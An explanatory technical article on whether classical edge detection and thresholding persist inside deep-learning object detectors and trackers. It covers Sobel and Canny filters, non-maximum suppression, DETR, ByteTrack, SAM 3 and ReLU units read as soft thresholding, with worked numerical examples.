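# Whether edge detection and thresholding persist inside deep-learning object detectors and trackers

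## Edge detection, thresholding and what it would mean for them to persist

Edge detection finds the places in an image where brightness or colour changes sharply. Thresholding compares a value with a cut-off and treats it differently above and below. For decades, programs that found objects in pictures or followed them through video relied heavily on hand-written versions of these operations. Since about 2012, deep learning has taken over most of that work. A modern object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a box, a class name and a score for each object in it. A tracker follows objects from one video frame to the next and keeps track of which is which. Both learn most of their behaviour from examples, but textbooks and surveys often describe such networks as still detecting edges and applying thresholds internally.

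*Classic versus deep learning approaches to address computer vision challenges* (Ofir and Nebel, 2021) defines classic methods as those that do not depend on machine learning, such as the edge detector John Canny published in 1986. Whole systems are harder to classify this way. *Deep Learning vs. Traditional Computer Vision* (O' Mahony, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) describes how older object detectors worked. A program extracted small informative patches from images, often using edge detection, corner detection or thresholding, and combined them into a definition of each class of object. It then searched new images for enough of the same patches. A trained classifier often made the final classification, so many of these older systems also used machine learning, but an engineer still chose which features to compute. This took judgement and long trial and error, and became more cumbersome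 with every class added. In deep learning, the features are learned during training, so finding out what a trained network computes requires investigation because nobody specified it.

### The image gradient and the Sobel filter

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. An edge is a place where neighbouring numbers differ sharply.

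The image gradient measures the jump in brightness at each pixel with two numbers, fx for the rate of change from left to right and fy for the rate from top to bottom. The gradient magnitude, M = √(fx² + fy²), is the steepness of the change, and the angle arctan(fy/fx) gives the direction in which brightness changes fastest. The edge runs at right angles to that direction. *A Review of Classic Edge Detectors* (Spontón and Cardelino, 2015) shows that the early detectors of Roberts, Prewitt and Sobel differ only in the filter they use to estimate fx and fy, after which they all compute M and apply a threshold.

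The crudest estimate of fx is the right-hand neighbour minus the pixel itself, and a single noisy pixel is enough to spoil it. The Sobel filter steadies the estimate by taking the difference across three rows and giving the middle row double weight. Girod (2013), in *Gradient Based Edge Detectors*, gives the weights for horizontal change as

```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

A grid of weights like this is called a filter, or kernel. To apply it, a program lays it over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath, and adds the nine products. Suppose the three rows of a patch are all 10, 10, 90, so it is dark on the left and brighter on the right. The top row contributes −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, the middle row −20 + 0 + 180 = 160, and the bottom row another 80, for a horizontal response of 320. The filter for vertical change, the same grid turned 90 degrees, gives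 −120 from the top row and +120 from the bottom, which add up to 0. The magnitude is therefore 320, and a program with a threshold of 100 marks an edge at the centre pixel. On a patch of even grey, both filters give 0 because the weights in each add up to zero.

If the rows read 90, 10, 10 instead, the horizontal response is −320. The sign records the edge's polarity, meaning which side is brighter, and taking the magnitude discards it. The filter also thickens edges. In a row reading 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, the pixels on both sides of the jump score 320, so a one-step edge becomes a line two pixels wide. The University of Edinburgh's tutorial page *Sobel Edge Detector* notes that natural edges often produce lines several pixels wide and may need thinning.

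The meaning of a threshold also depends on the scale of the filter. Spontón and Cardelino divide the Sobel weights by four, so the same patch scores 80 and falls below a threshold of 100. They avoid this problem by setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image, but someone still has to choose the fraction, and a smaller one gives more and thicker edges. In some images, no threshold works. In the Edinburgh tutorial, a threshold of 150 cleanly separated all the edges of an object from the background, but after random noise with a standard deviation of 15 was added, no threshold removed all the noise and kept the object's edges.

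### Canny's method

Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, derived an edge filter from three criteria: it should rarely miss a real edge or mark a false one, it should place its mark close to the true centre of the edge, and it should mark each edge only once. Without the last criterion, the best filter for a step in brightness is a difference of boxes, the sum of the pixels on one side minus the sum on the other, and its response to a noisy step has many sharp peaks near the edge. With all three criteria, numerical optimisation gave a smooth filter, which Canny approximated by the slope of a Gaussian (a bell curve). The approximation does about 20 percent worse on the combined measure of detection and localisation, but takes much less computation in two dimensions. For any filter in this family, making it wider suppresses more noise but places the edge less exactly.

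The basic method then runs as follows.

1. The program smooths the image with a Gaussian blur, so that isolated noisy pixels matter less.
2. It computes the gradient of the smoothed image, with a magnitude and a direction at every pixel.
3. It thins the result. A pixel survives only if its magnitude is a local maximum along the gradient direction, that is, across the edge. This is non-maximum suppression, a name that programmers of object detectors also use for the deletion of overlapping boxes.
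4. It compares the surviving pixels with two thresholds. Pixels above the high one are strong edge points, pixels between the two are weak ones, and the rest go. In Canny's implementation the high threshold was two to three times the low one, and an estimate of the noise in the image set the level of both.
5. It keeps a weak point only if a connected chain of points above the low threshold joins it to a strong one.

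The last two steps together make up hysteresis thresholding. Canny introduced them to combat streaking, in which noise breaks a continuous edge into dashes. If the response along a contour averages exactly the value of a single threshold, slight noise will push it below the threshold about half the time. Suppose instead that there are two thresholds, 100 and 40, and that the strengths along a contour are 120, 70, 55, 90 and 30. The method keeps the first four points, since each connects to the 120, and discards an isolated speck of strength 70 elsewhere in the image. A single threshold at 100 would have kept only one point of the contour, and a single threshold at 40 would have kept the speck.

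The fuller version of Canny's detector used filters of several widths and added elongated filters at six orientations, which detect long straight edges better than round filters do. An edge midway between two of the six orientations still produces about 85 percent of the full response. The filters a network learns in training can be compared with this bank of oriented filters at several scales.

These methods all find changes in brightness, which are not the same as object outlines. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Canny Edge Detector*, the output misses some of the object's edges, and many of the edges it does contain come only from reflections. Lowering the high threshold from 255 to 150 recovered most of the missing outline but also brought in more noise. Similarly, when Canny added wider filters to narrow ones, the extra edges in many images were mostly shadows, shading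 and borders between textures. Evidence that a network responds to edges is therefore not enough to show that it traces objects.

### Global thresholding and template matching

Thresholding can also work directly on brightness. Global thresholding turns every pixel brighter than a single cut-off white and every darker one black. A programmer can pick the cut-off by hand or use an algorithm such as Otsu's method (1979), which picks the value that makes brightness vary least within the two resulting groups. Global thresholding suits scenes where the object differs from its background in the same way across the whole image, and it breaks down under uneven lighting. Thresholds can also be applied to colour. O' Mahony and colleagues give the example of sorting two products on a conveyor belt, one with red paint and one with blue. A neural network could learn to do this, but a simple colour threshold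 is enough.

Template matching searches for a particular pattern by sliding a small picture of the target over the image and computing a similarity score at each position, such as the sum of the products of overlapping pixels. The best-scoring position is the match. Programs usually normalise the score, since a raw sum of products favours bright areas. The method works poorly when the object turns, changes size or is partly hidden.

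The arithmetic is the same as for the Sobel filter. A small grid slides over the image and takes a weighted sum at every position. One can think of the Sobel kernel as a template for a tiny piece of edge.

### How a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer, the main building block of most image networks, also performs this sliding weighted sum. It lays a kernel over a patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products, and adds a number called the bias. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example in which a 2×2 kernel with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 over the pixels 0, 1, 3, 4 produces 0 + 1 + 6 + 12 = 19. The kernel then moves along by a pixel, and the results form a new grid, the feature map.

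Real layers have many kernels, often dozens or hundreds, each producing its own feature map. A unit, or channel, is one kernel together with the map it produces. In a standard layer each kernel spans all the channels of its input, so a 3×3 kernel on a colour image has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue. An activation function usually follows, most simply the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer takes the resulting maps as its input. A value after two 2×2 layers depends on nine pixels of the image, and a value after ten layers depends on many more, so later units can respond to larger patterns.

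The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired output and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces this error. The method is called gradient descent, but its gradient is the slope of the error with respect to the weights and is unrelated to the image gradient.

The textbook chapter first builds an edge detector by hand and then trains one. Its image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, white with a black band down the middle. A hand-set kernel with the two weights 1 and −1 gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. The kernel detects only vertical edges, so it gives all zeros when the image is turned on its side. The example then trains a layer, starting from random weights, to reproduce the original output. In one run, the weights after ten rounds are 1.04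 and −0.93, close to the hand-set values.

This example shows that a convolutional layer can represent an edge filter and that gradient descent can find one when the training target is itself an edge map. A detector is trained on boxes and class names, not edge maps, so its trained first-layer filters have to be inspected to see whether they resemble edge filters.

### What detectors and trackers consist of

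Most detectors have two main parts. The backbone, a long stack of layers, turns pixels into feature maps, and the detection head turns those maps into boxes, classes and scores. Some detectors, such as the original YOLO, do this in one pass. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box. Ordinary code often resizes the image before the network runs and sorts through the candidate boxes afterwards. Some newer backbones replace most of the convolutions with transformer layers, which mix information from across the whole image, but these backbones also normally begin by taking weighted sums of pixels.

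Developers often train the backbone on image classification first, the task of naming what a picture shows, and then train the whole detector on images with boxes. This is the main reason studies of image classifiers are relevant to detectors, since a detector that starts from a classifier's weights also starts with its filters. But further training can change those filters, and some detectors are trained from scratch. Classifiers also have no detection head, so studying them can't show how a detector turns features into boxes.

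Trackers come in two broad designs. The first runs a detector on every frame and links the boxes across frames. It predicts where each known object should be in the current frame and pairs these predictions with the new detections by overlap, appearance or both. This kind of tracker therefore processes edges however its detector does. The second design follows a single target that someone marks in the first frame. A network computes features for the target and for a search area in the current frame, and the best match between them gives the target's new location. This is template matching on feature maps instead of raw pixels, and it adds a comparison step that detectors don't have.

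### Three senses of persisting

The claim that old operations survive inside trained networks takes several forms. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes kernels in early layers as "queries" for an edge or a corner, and those in later layers as queries for whole objects such as letters. *A Survey* (2015), an introduction to the history of deep-learning models, says the most amazing fact about convolutional networks is that the kernels they learn usually resemble human-designed edge detectors. O' Mahony and colleagues also describe kernels as detecting features such as edges, but add that convolution itself is a widely used image-processing technique, citing Sobel edge detection as an example.

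The point about convolution is arithmetic and holds for every convolutional layer, even one with random weights, whereas the point about learned kernels depends on training and could hold for one network but not another. Both points are about convolutional networks in general. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* describes YOLO and Faster R-CNN as systems built on convolutional layers, which makes the claim about learned kernels plausible for detectors, but it does not test that claim on one.

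It helps to separate three things that "persist" can mean.

An operation persists as an explicit step if a programmer wrote it into the code around or inside the network. For example, a line that discards every box with a score under 0.3 is thresholding. Reading the code is enough to tell whether such a step is present, because training doesn't add or remove it.

Edge detection or thresholding persists as a built-in operation if a layer's arithmetic performs it regardless of what the layer has learned. The ReLU is the obvious candidate for thresholding, since it sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged in every network that uses it. This kind of persistence can be shown by calculation on paper, so any dispute is about whether the arithmetic should be called edge detection or thresholding.

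Edge detection persists as a learned operation if training gives the network weights that perform it. Otherwise it can persist only as an explicit step, because a sliding weighted sum does not inherently favour edges. The weights 1 and −1 pick out a change in brightness, for example, while ½ and ½ blur it. To find out whether a network has learned edge detection, someone has to inspect its trained filters or record which units respond to test images, and the result may differ between networks.

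An operation can persist in more than one sense at once. In a template-matching tracker, the sliding sum of products is built into the convolutional layers, the patterns those layers respond to are learned, and a programmer deliberately added the step that compares the target with the search area. A detector may also have learned dozens of edge filters even if its code contains none.

Whether edge detection persists also depends on how much of it has to survive. An edge-like filter, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, followed by a ReLU, corresponds to the gradient step of Canny's method for one orientation and one polarity, plus a cut-off. It does not thin the edge to a line or keep weak points that connect to a strong one. Later layers might or might not do something similar. "The network performs edge detection" can therefore mean anything from applying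 a single filter to producing a finished outline, and evidence for the filter is much easier to find.

An operation can be well documented in a network and still matter little to the result. A unit may respond reliably to edges while later layers give its output almost no weight, or while other units carry the same information. Inspecting filters cannot rule this out, so a researcher has to remove or replace the filter, or alter the edges in the image, and measure how the predicted boxes change. If deleting the edge-like filters from a trained detector makes accuracy collapse, that detector relied on them, which is unsurprising because every later layer was trained on their output. Testing whether detection needs such filters at all requires training a network without them.

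## Classical steps written into detector and tracker code

Explicit classical steps are visible in places such as a model's code, its default settings or the paper that introduced it. In object detectors and trackers, most of these steps act on the network's output rather than the input image.

### Score cut-offs and non-maximum suppression

A YOLO detector divides the image into several grids and predicts a box for each grid cell. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, which gives 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidate boxes, however few objects the image contains. Nearly all the candidates have scores close to zero, so code that runs after the network deletes every box that scores below a cut-off. This is the same comparison as in global thresholding, applied to a learned score instead of brightness.

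The right cut-off depends on the purpose. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) used a cut-off of 0.01 when they benchmarked two older YOLO models. The usual measure of accuracy, average precision (AP, from 0 to 100), ranks boxes from highest score to lowest. False alarms at the bottom of the ranking barely lower AP, and a correct box there can still raise it. The same setting would cover an on-screen picture in boxes, so programmers normally choose a much higher value for display.

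Several neighbouring cells often produce high-scoring boxes for the same object, so a score cut-off leaves duplicates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting every other box, usually of the same class, whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold. It then repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains, until it has processed them all.

Suppose two 10×10-pixel boxes have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and one lies 2 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120 ≈ 0.67. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the program deletes the box that scored 0.8. At 0.7, it keeps both. If the boxes belong to two people standing close together, the 0.5 threshold loses one of them, but raising it to 0.7 leaves more duplicates elsewhere in the image.

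The exact form of NMS can affect measured accuracy. Robinson and colleagues measured 49.7 AP for the medium-sized YOLO11, whose developers had reported 51.5. They think the difference is probably because the developers evaluated the model with multi-class NMS but deploy it with single-class NMS.

The thinning step in Canny's method and the step that removes duplicate boxes in detectors are both called non-maximum suppression, and both keep only the strongest of several neighbouring responses. Canny's step needs no threshold because the pixel grid fixes which neighbours count. Boxes have no such grid, so someone has to choose how much two boxes must overlap before the lower-scoring one is removed.

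Box NMS and Canny's non-maximum suppression can also treat the same pattern differently. Suppose a detector outputs three 10×10 boxes in a row, each 3 pixels to the right of the last, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Adjacent boxes have an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54, and the outer two have an IoU of 40/160 = 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, NMS removes the second box because it overlaps the first too much, but keeps the third. Given three adjacent pixels across an edge with strengths of 90, 80 and 70, Canny's step would keep only the first, because it compares the third pixel with the second whether or not the second is kept. The larger difference is that Canny's step works on image gradients, while a detector's NMS works on a list of boxes and scores, so the presence of NMS is not evidence of edge detection.

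### Assigning boxes to objects during training

Training also needs thresholds, because the program must match each of thousands of candidate boxes to a labelled object or to background. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015) uses IoU for this in the part of the network that proposes regions. A candidate counts as an object if its IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Training ignores those in between. For a 10×10 object, a candidate of the same size shifted by 1 pixel has an IoU of 0.82 and counts as an object. A shift of 3 pixels gives 0.54, which is ignored, and a shift of 6 gives 0.25, which is background. The best candidate for each object counts as a match even if its IoU is below 0.7.

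Some newer detectors rank candidates instead of applying a fixed IoU threshold. YOLO26 (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026) takes the candidates whose centre points lie inside the labelled box, ranks them by a combination of class score and IoU, and keeps the best ten for its dense output. Centre points on the finest grid are 8 pixels apart, so an object 5 pixels wide can fall between them and contribute nothing to training. The developers fixed this with another threshold. If a side of the labelled box is shorter than the finest grid spacing, the program temporarily lengthens that side, by default to the spacing of the next grid, while it looks for candidates. It still trains the network to predict the true box.

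These assignment rules run only during training. They influence the weights but don't appear in the deployed detector's code.

### How DETR removed NMS

Detectors produce duplicates partly because training assigns candidates to objects by IoU. If three candidates overlap a dog well enough, training rewards all three for detecting it, and NMS has to remove two of them afterwards. DETR, a transformer-based detector by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), changes the training target so that training rewards only one prediction for each object.

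DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, far more than the objects in a typical image. Each prediction is either a class and a box or "no object". During training, the code computes a cost for every pairing of a prediction with a labelled object. This cost is the box error minus the probability that the prediction gives to the object's class. The box error combines the differences between the two boxes' coordinates with a measure based on IoU. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost.

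Suppose an image contains one dog. Prediction A gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and has a box error of 0.2, while prediction B has a probability of 0.8 and a box error of 0.3. The algorithm subtracts the probability from the box error, which gives −0.7 for A and −0.5 for B. It pairs A with the dog because A's result is lower, and B's target becomes "no object", although its box is nearly as good. Over many images, the network learns to suppress duplicates. Most predictions have no object to match, so the training program divides the weight of the "no object" class by ten to keep it from dominating training.

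One-to-one matching may not eliminate the need for NMS without a suitable architecture. Carion and colleagues point out that some earlier detectors also trained with this matching, but NMS could still improve their results. Those detectors related their predictions to each other only through convolutional or fully connected layers, while DETR's transformer lets every prediction draw on all the others before the final output. DETR roughly matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. It did better on large objects and worse on small ones, and took much longer to train.

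DETR still removes duplicate detections, but through a learned operation instead of an explicit step. It uses IoU as a smooth term in the training loss rather than as a threshold in the deployed code.

### Which detectors of 2025 and 2026 still use NMS

Jocher and colleagues write that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, while descendants of DETR generally do not. The table also draws on *YOLO26* (2025), an outside overview of that model, and *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a detector with a DETR-style output stage.

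| Detector | Duplicate removal when it runs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (2023), YOLO11 (2024) | NMS | Robinson and colleagues |
| YOLOv13 (2025) | NMS | *YOLO26* |
| D-FINE (2024), RF-DETR (2025) | No NMS | Robinson and colleagues |
| YOLO26 (2026) | No NMS by default, NMS as an option | Jocher and colleagues |
| GTR (2026) | No NMS | Feng and colleagues |

YOLO26 has two detection heads on a shared backbone. The default head learns from one matched candidate per object and doesn't need NMS. The other learns from up to ten candidates per object, outputs all 8,400 boxes and needs NMS, but is usually slightly more accurate. Some software for running models on small devices lacks an operation that the default head requires. When a model is exported for that software, the export program switches to the other head, so the exported model still needs NMS.

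YOLO26 drops NMS and its overlap threshold, but its default head returns up to 300 scored boxes per image, so a program that shows only the likely objects still has to choose a score cut-off. The 2025 overview therefore goes too far in saying that the change removes the dependence on hand-tuned thresholds. It also goes too far in calling YOLO26 the first YOLO release without NMS, since Jocher and colleagues credit the two-head design to the earlier YOLOv10.

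DETR-style detectors also select by score. In GTR, the network generates many rough proposals, and a rule in the code passes only those with the highest class scores to the final stage. Keeping the top k candidates works like a threshold set for each image at the score of the kth-ranked candidate. To save time, RF-DETR lets users reduce the number of candidates in a similar way after training.

Detectors can reach high accuracy without NMS. Among the largest models that Feng and colleagues compare on COCO, the top four all descend from DETR: GTR (59.4 AP), D-FINE (59.3), RF-DETR (58.6) and LW-DETR (58.3). The largest YOLO26 has 56.9. These models also differ in backbone and training data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of NMS.

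### Linking boxes across frames

A tracker that starts from a detector's boxes needs further code to match each box to an object. *The Progression of Transformers from Language to Vision to MOT* (Kamboj, 2024) describes SORT, an influential early design, as a learned detector combined with two classical algorithms: a Kalman filter to estimate each object's motion and the Hungarian algorithm to link boxes with objects. SORT deliberately does not try to recognise objects that return after an absence, because this would slow it down.

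The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, keeps an estimate of each object's position, size and speed, along with the estimate's uncertainty. In each frame, it predicts the new values and then corrects them using the detector's measurement. If an object is estimated to be at x = 100 and moving right at 5 pixels per frame, the filter predicts 105 for the next frame. If the detector then measures 109, the filter moves its estimate from 105 towards 109 by a fraction P/(P + R) of the difference, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If both are 4, the fraction is one half and the new estimate is 107. If the detector is noisier, with R = 12, the fraction is one quarter and the new estimate is 106. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way. When the detector misses the object, the filter uses the prediction as its estimate, and the uncertainty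 grows.

Next, the tracker computes the IoU between every predicted box and every new detection and finds the pairing with the highest total IoU. Taking the best single pair first can match the wrong boxes. Suppose two objects have predicted boxes of 10×10 pixels in the same row, with left edges at 0 and 4, and both objects have moved 3 pixels further than predicted, so the detections start at 3 and 7. The largest IoU, 0.82, is between the prediction at 4 and the detection at 3, which belong to different objects. Matching them leaves the prediction at 0 with the detection at 7, for an IoU of only 0.18. A tracker that requires at least 0.3 would reject this second pair, lose one object and give the other detection a new identity. The correct pairs each have an IoU of 0.54. Their sum, 1.08, is higher than the other pairing's 1.00, so the Hungarian algorithm selects them. DETR uses the same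 algorithm in training, but the tracker runs it on every frame.

Researchers still build trackers of this kind. *SAMOFT* (2026) keeps the two stages of detecting objects and then linking them, and adds pixel-level motion cues from a pretrained segmentation network.

### Two thresholds in ByteTrack and in Canny's method

Early trackers of this type usually discarded weak detections before linking. When a person walks behind a lamp post, the detector's score may fall from 0.9 to 0.3 even though the box is still in the right place, and the track breaks. *ByteTrack* (Zhang et al., 2022) uses two thresholds to prevent this, typically 0.6 and 0.1. It first links detections above 0.6 to the predicted boxes, then tries to link those between 0.1 and 0.6 to the tracks still without a match. It discards weak detections that match nothing, but unmatched strong ones can start new tracks.

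ByteTrack keeps a low-scoring detection only if it matches an existing track. This closely resembles hysteresis thresholding in Canny's method, which keeps weak edge pixels only if they connect to strong ones. If an object's scores over five frames are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, ByteTrack can track it through all five, much as Canny's method keeps the faint middle of a contour.

The analogy between Canny's method and ByteTrack fails in two ways. Canny's method follows a contour in both directions, so it also keeps weak points that come before the first strong one. ByteTrack works forwards in time, so if an object's scores in successive frames are 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, it discards the first two detections because no track exists yet for them to join. Canny's method also keeps every weak point in a connected chain, whereas each ByteTrack track can take at most one detection per frame, and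 that detection must overlap the position the Kalman filter predicts.

The two methods also threshold different quantities, the steepness of a change in brightness in Canny and a network's score for a whole object in ByteTrack. Their decision logic is similar, but that does not make ByteTrack an edge detector.

### SAM 3 and trackers trained end to end

SAM 3, a Meta model from November 2025, finds, outlines and tracks everything in a video that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". It has a DETR-style detector and a separate tracking network that share a backbone (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). The tracking network carries each object's mask (the set of pixels that belong to it) from frame to frame, using a memory of how the object looked before. This learned step does the job of the Kalman filter in SORT.

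Much of the rest is ordinary code. A simple rule based on IoU matches the masks from the tracking network with the new detections, and unmatched detections become new objects. The program delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second of video, to check these new objects. Each one gets +1 for every frame in which it matches a detection and −1 for every other frame, and the program deletes it if the total is below zero. If two tracks overlap the same detection with an IoU of at least 0.1 in eight or more frames, the program removes the newer track. Every 16 frames, it restarts the tracking network from a fresh detection if the old and new masks have an IoU of at least 0.8 and both scores exceed 0.8.

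Hugging Face's *SAM3 Video* (2025), the documentation of a widely used version of the model, also lists an NMS step for detections, with an IoU threshold of 0.1. So a system built around a DETR-style detector can still use NMS. The same page gives a score cut-off of 0.5 for keeping a detection and 0.7 for starting a new object. A detection that scores 0.6 can therefore support an object already being tracked but cannot introduce one, which is the same asymmetry as in ByteTrack. Another setting fills small holes in the masks and removes stray specks, with a default area of 16 pixels. This kind of clean-up is older than deep learning and is one of the few explicit steps here that act on pixels, though the pixels belong to a predicted mask rather than the photograph.

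These rules affect the results. Hugging Face warns that processing a live stream, where the program can't wait for later frames, disables the checks on unmatched and duplicate objects. This may lead to more false detections and duplicate tracks. The later SAM 3.1 changes the learned part of the system. Meta says it tracks objects jointly through a shared memory and runs about seven times faster with 128 objects.

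Trackers trained end to end replace more of this code with learning. In *MOTR*, by Zeng and colleagues (2022), and *TrackFormer*, by Meinhardt and colleagues (2022), the network passes an internal vector for each object from one frame to the next, and the box it predicts from that vector keeps the object's identity. This removes the Kalman filter and the separate matching step, but score thresholds remain. MOTR starts tracking an object when its score exceeds one threshold and drops it when its score stays below a lower threshold for several frames. TrackFormer also keeps a permissive form of NMS, which deletes a box only when its IoU with another exceeds 0.9.

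### No edge filter before the network

The published designs of YOLO26, RF-DETR, GTR and SAM 3 include no Sobel filter, Canny step or brightness thresholding. SAM 3 resizes each image to a fixed square, usually 1008 by 1008 pixels, and passes it to its backbone. GTR divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses learned weights to convert each patch into a list of numbers. Papers can omit minor code details, but an edge filter in front of the network would be unusual, and researchers who add one generally present it as a contribution.

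So these systems still include thresholding as an explicit step, mostly after the network and on scores or overlaps, but they have no explicit edge detection step. Reading the code cannot show whether training has turned any of the weights into edge filters, because the line that runs a convolutional layer is the same before and after training.

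## Thresholding inside network layers

A convolutional layer with a ReLU outputs a positive number only where the filter response exceeds a cut-off set by the bias. A bias of −b puts the cut-off at b. For example, with a bias of −100, a Sobel response of 320 becomes 220, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A weaker edge's response of 70 becomes −30, which the ReLU turns into 0.

An equally strong edge of the opposite polarity has a response of −320. The bias lowers this to −420, and the ReLU returns 0. A classical Sobel program would mark both edges because it thresholds the magnitude, but a single ReLU unit with this filter responds to only one polarity. The same is true of any antisymmetric filter, whose weights all change sign when the filter is rotated 180 degrees. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac, 2025) found that most kernels in the early layers of two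 image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, are close to this type.

### Recovering the absolute response

A second unit with the opposite weights responds to the other polarity, and adding the two outputs gives the absolute value:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

For x = −320, the first term is 0 and the second is 320. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) draws this as a two-layer ReLU network with weights of +1 and −1, and compares it to a full-wave rectifier, a circuit that turns alternating current into direct current. If both units also have a bias of −100, their sum is max(|x| − 100, 0), which is 220 for both x = 320 and x = −320.

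The full gradient magnitude, M = √(fx² + fy²), takes more units because an edge can run in any direction. *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) gives an identity that also applies here. The change in brightness in direction α is fx·cos α + fy·sin α, which a single filter can compute. Averaging the ReLU outputs of such filters over all directions and multiplying by π gives exactly M. A few directions are enough for an approximation. With four filters 90 degrees apart, an edge of magnitude 320 is estimated at 251 if it is vertical and 355 if it is diagonal. With eight, the estimate stays between 303 and 328. One layer of oriented filters, followed by a layer that sums their outputs, can therefore approximate the gradient step of a classical edge detector without squares or square roots, though this doesn't show that a trained detector contains such a group of filters.

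### Hard and soft thresholding

Signal processing has two standard ways of removing small values while keeping large ones. Hard thresholding sets a value to zero if its absolute value is at most λ and otherwise leaves it alone. Soft thresholding also moves every surviving value towards zero by λ:

S(x) = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ, 0)

The table applies both to four filter responses with λ = 100, next to a classical yes-or-no threshold and a ReLU unit.

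| Filter response | Yes-or-no threshold on magnitude | Hard | Soft | ReLU with bias −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1 | 320 | 220 | 220 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −320 | 1 | −320 | −220 | 0 |

The last two columns agree for positive responses, so a ReLU with a negative bias is one-sided soft thresholding. Two ReLU units with opposite weights give the two-sided version if the next layer subtracts their outputs instead of adding them.

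The ReLU removes weak positive responses, the usual purpose of a threshold in edge detection, only if the bias is negative. With a bias of 0, it removes responses of one polarity and keeps even the faintest of the other. With a bias of +100, it passes every response above −100, so a patch of uniform grey produces an output of 100.

Many detectors also have a normalisation step between the filter and the activation, which moves the cut-off. The step subtracts a mean m from the response, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. If γ is positive, the ReLU output is above zero when the original response exceeds m − βs/γ. With m = 40, s = 80, γ = 1 and β = −0.75, the cut-off is again 100.

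Even with a negative bias, the operation differs from classical thresholding in several ways. Training sets a separate cut-off for each channel, whereas an engineer usually sets one for the whole image. The output is the response minus the cut-off, so later layers receive different values for responses of 320 and 120, whereas a classical program typically outputs a map of zeros and ones. A network could build such a map, since max(0, x − 100) − max(0, x − 101) is 0 up to a response of 100 and 1 from 101 upwards, but training a detector does not require it. Beyond the first layer, the cut-off applies to a sum over many channels, which need not correspond to brightness or to the steepness of an edge.

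### Convolutional networks as sparse coding

The link between ReLU and soft thresholding has led some researchers to a more ambitious reading, in which a whole convolutional network carries out a known signal-processing algorithm. Sparse coding describes a signal X as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed collection, called a dictionary. If the columns of a matrix D are the patterns, then X = DΓ, where Γ lists how much of each pattern the signal contains and most of its entries are zero. The task is to find Γ from X. A standard algorithm starts with Γ = 0 and repeats one step, written here without its step size:

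Γ ← S(Γ + Dᵀ(X − DΓ))

The bracket X − DΓ is the part of the signal that the current Γ leaves unexplained. Multiplying by Dᵀ measures how well each pattern matches that remainder, and the soft threshold S sets weak matches to zero. On the first pass Γ is zero, so the step reduces to S(DᵀX), a bank of linear filters followed by a soft threshold. This is equivalent to a convolutional layer with a negative bias and a ReLU, except that the soft threshold keeps strong negative matches and the ReLU sets them to zero.

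The later passes matter when patterns resemble one another. Suppose the dictionary holds two patterns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6, and the signal is 10 times the first. The filters give 10 and 6. With a cut-off of 1, a single pass gives 9 and 5, even though the signal contains none of the second pattern. Repeating the step converges to 9 and 0. A single pass can also isolate the first pattern, but only with a cut-off between 6 and 10. A cut-off of 7, for example, gives 3 and 0, which is less than a third of the first pattern's true strength.

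Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, extend this to many layers. They assume that the image is a sparse combination of small patterns, that the list of coefficients is itself a sparse combination of larger patterns, and so on. The simplest way to recover all the lists of coefficients is to filter and threshold once per layer. If the thresholding is one-sided and soft, this procedure is identical to running a convolutional network with ReLUs. Discarding negative coefficients does not limit the model in principle, because the dictionary of patterns can contain each pattern together with its negative, like the pair of opposite Sobel filters.

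They also prove when this works. Let μ be the largest inner product between two different patterns in a layer's dictionary (each scaled to length 1), and k the largest number of active patterns that touch any one patch. Let Γmin and Γmax be the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients in absolute value, and ε the error that arrives from the layer below. The condition at every layer is

k < ½ (1 + (1/μ)·(Γmin/Γmax)) − (1/μ)·(ε/Γmax)

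together with a suitable choice of cut-off. The layer then finds exactly the right set of active patterns, and the error in their strengths stays below a known bound. The bound can grow from layer to layer. It is also worse for soft than for hard thresholding, because soft thresholding shrinks the values it keeps. Strictly, this theorem covers a network with two-sided soft thresholding, not the ordinary ReLU.

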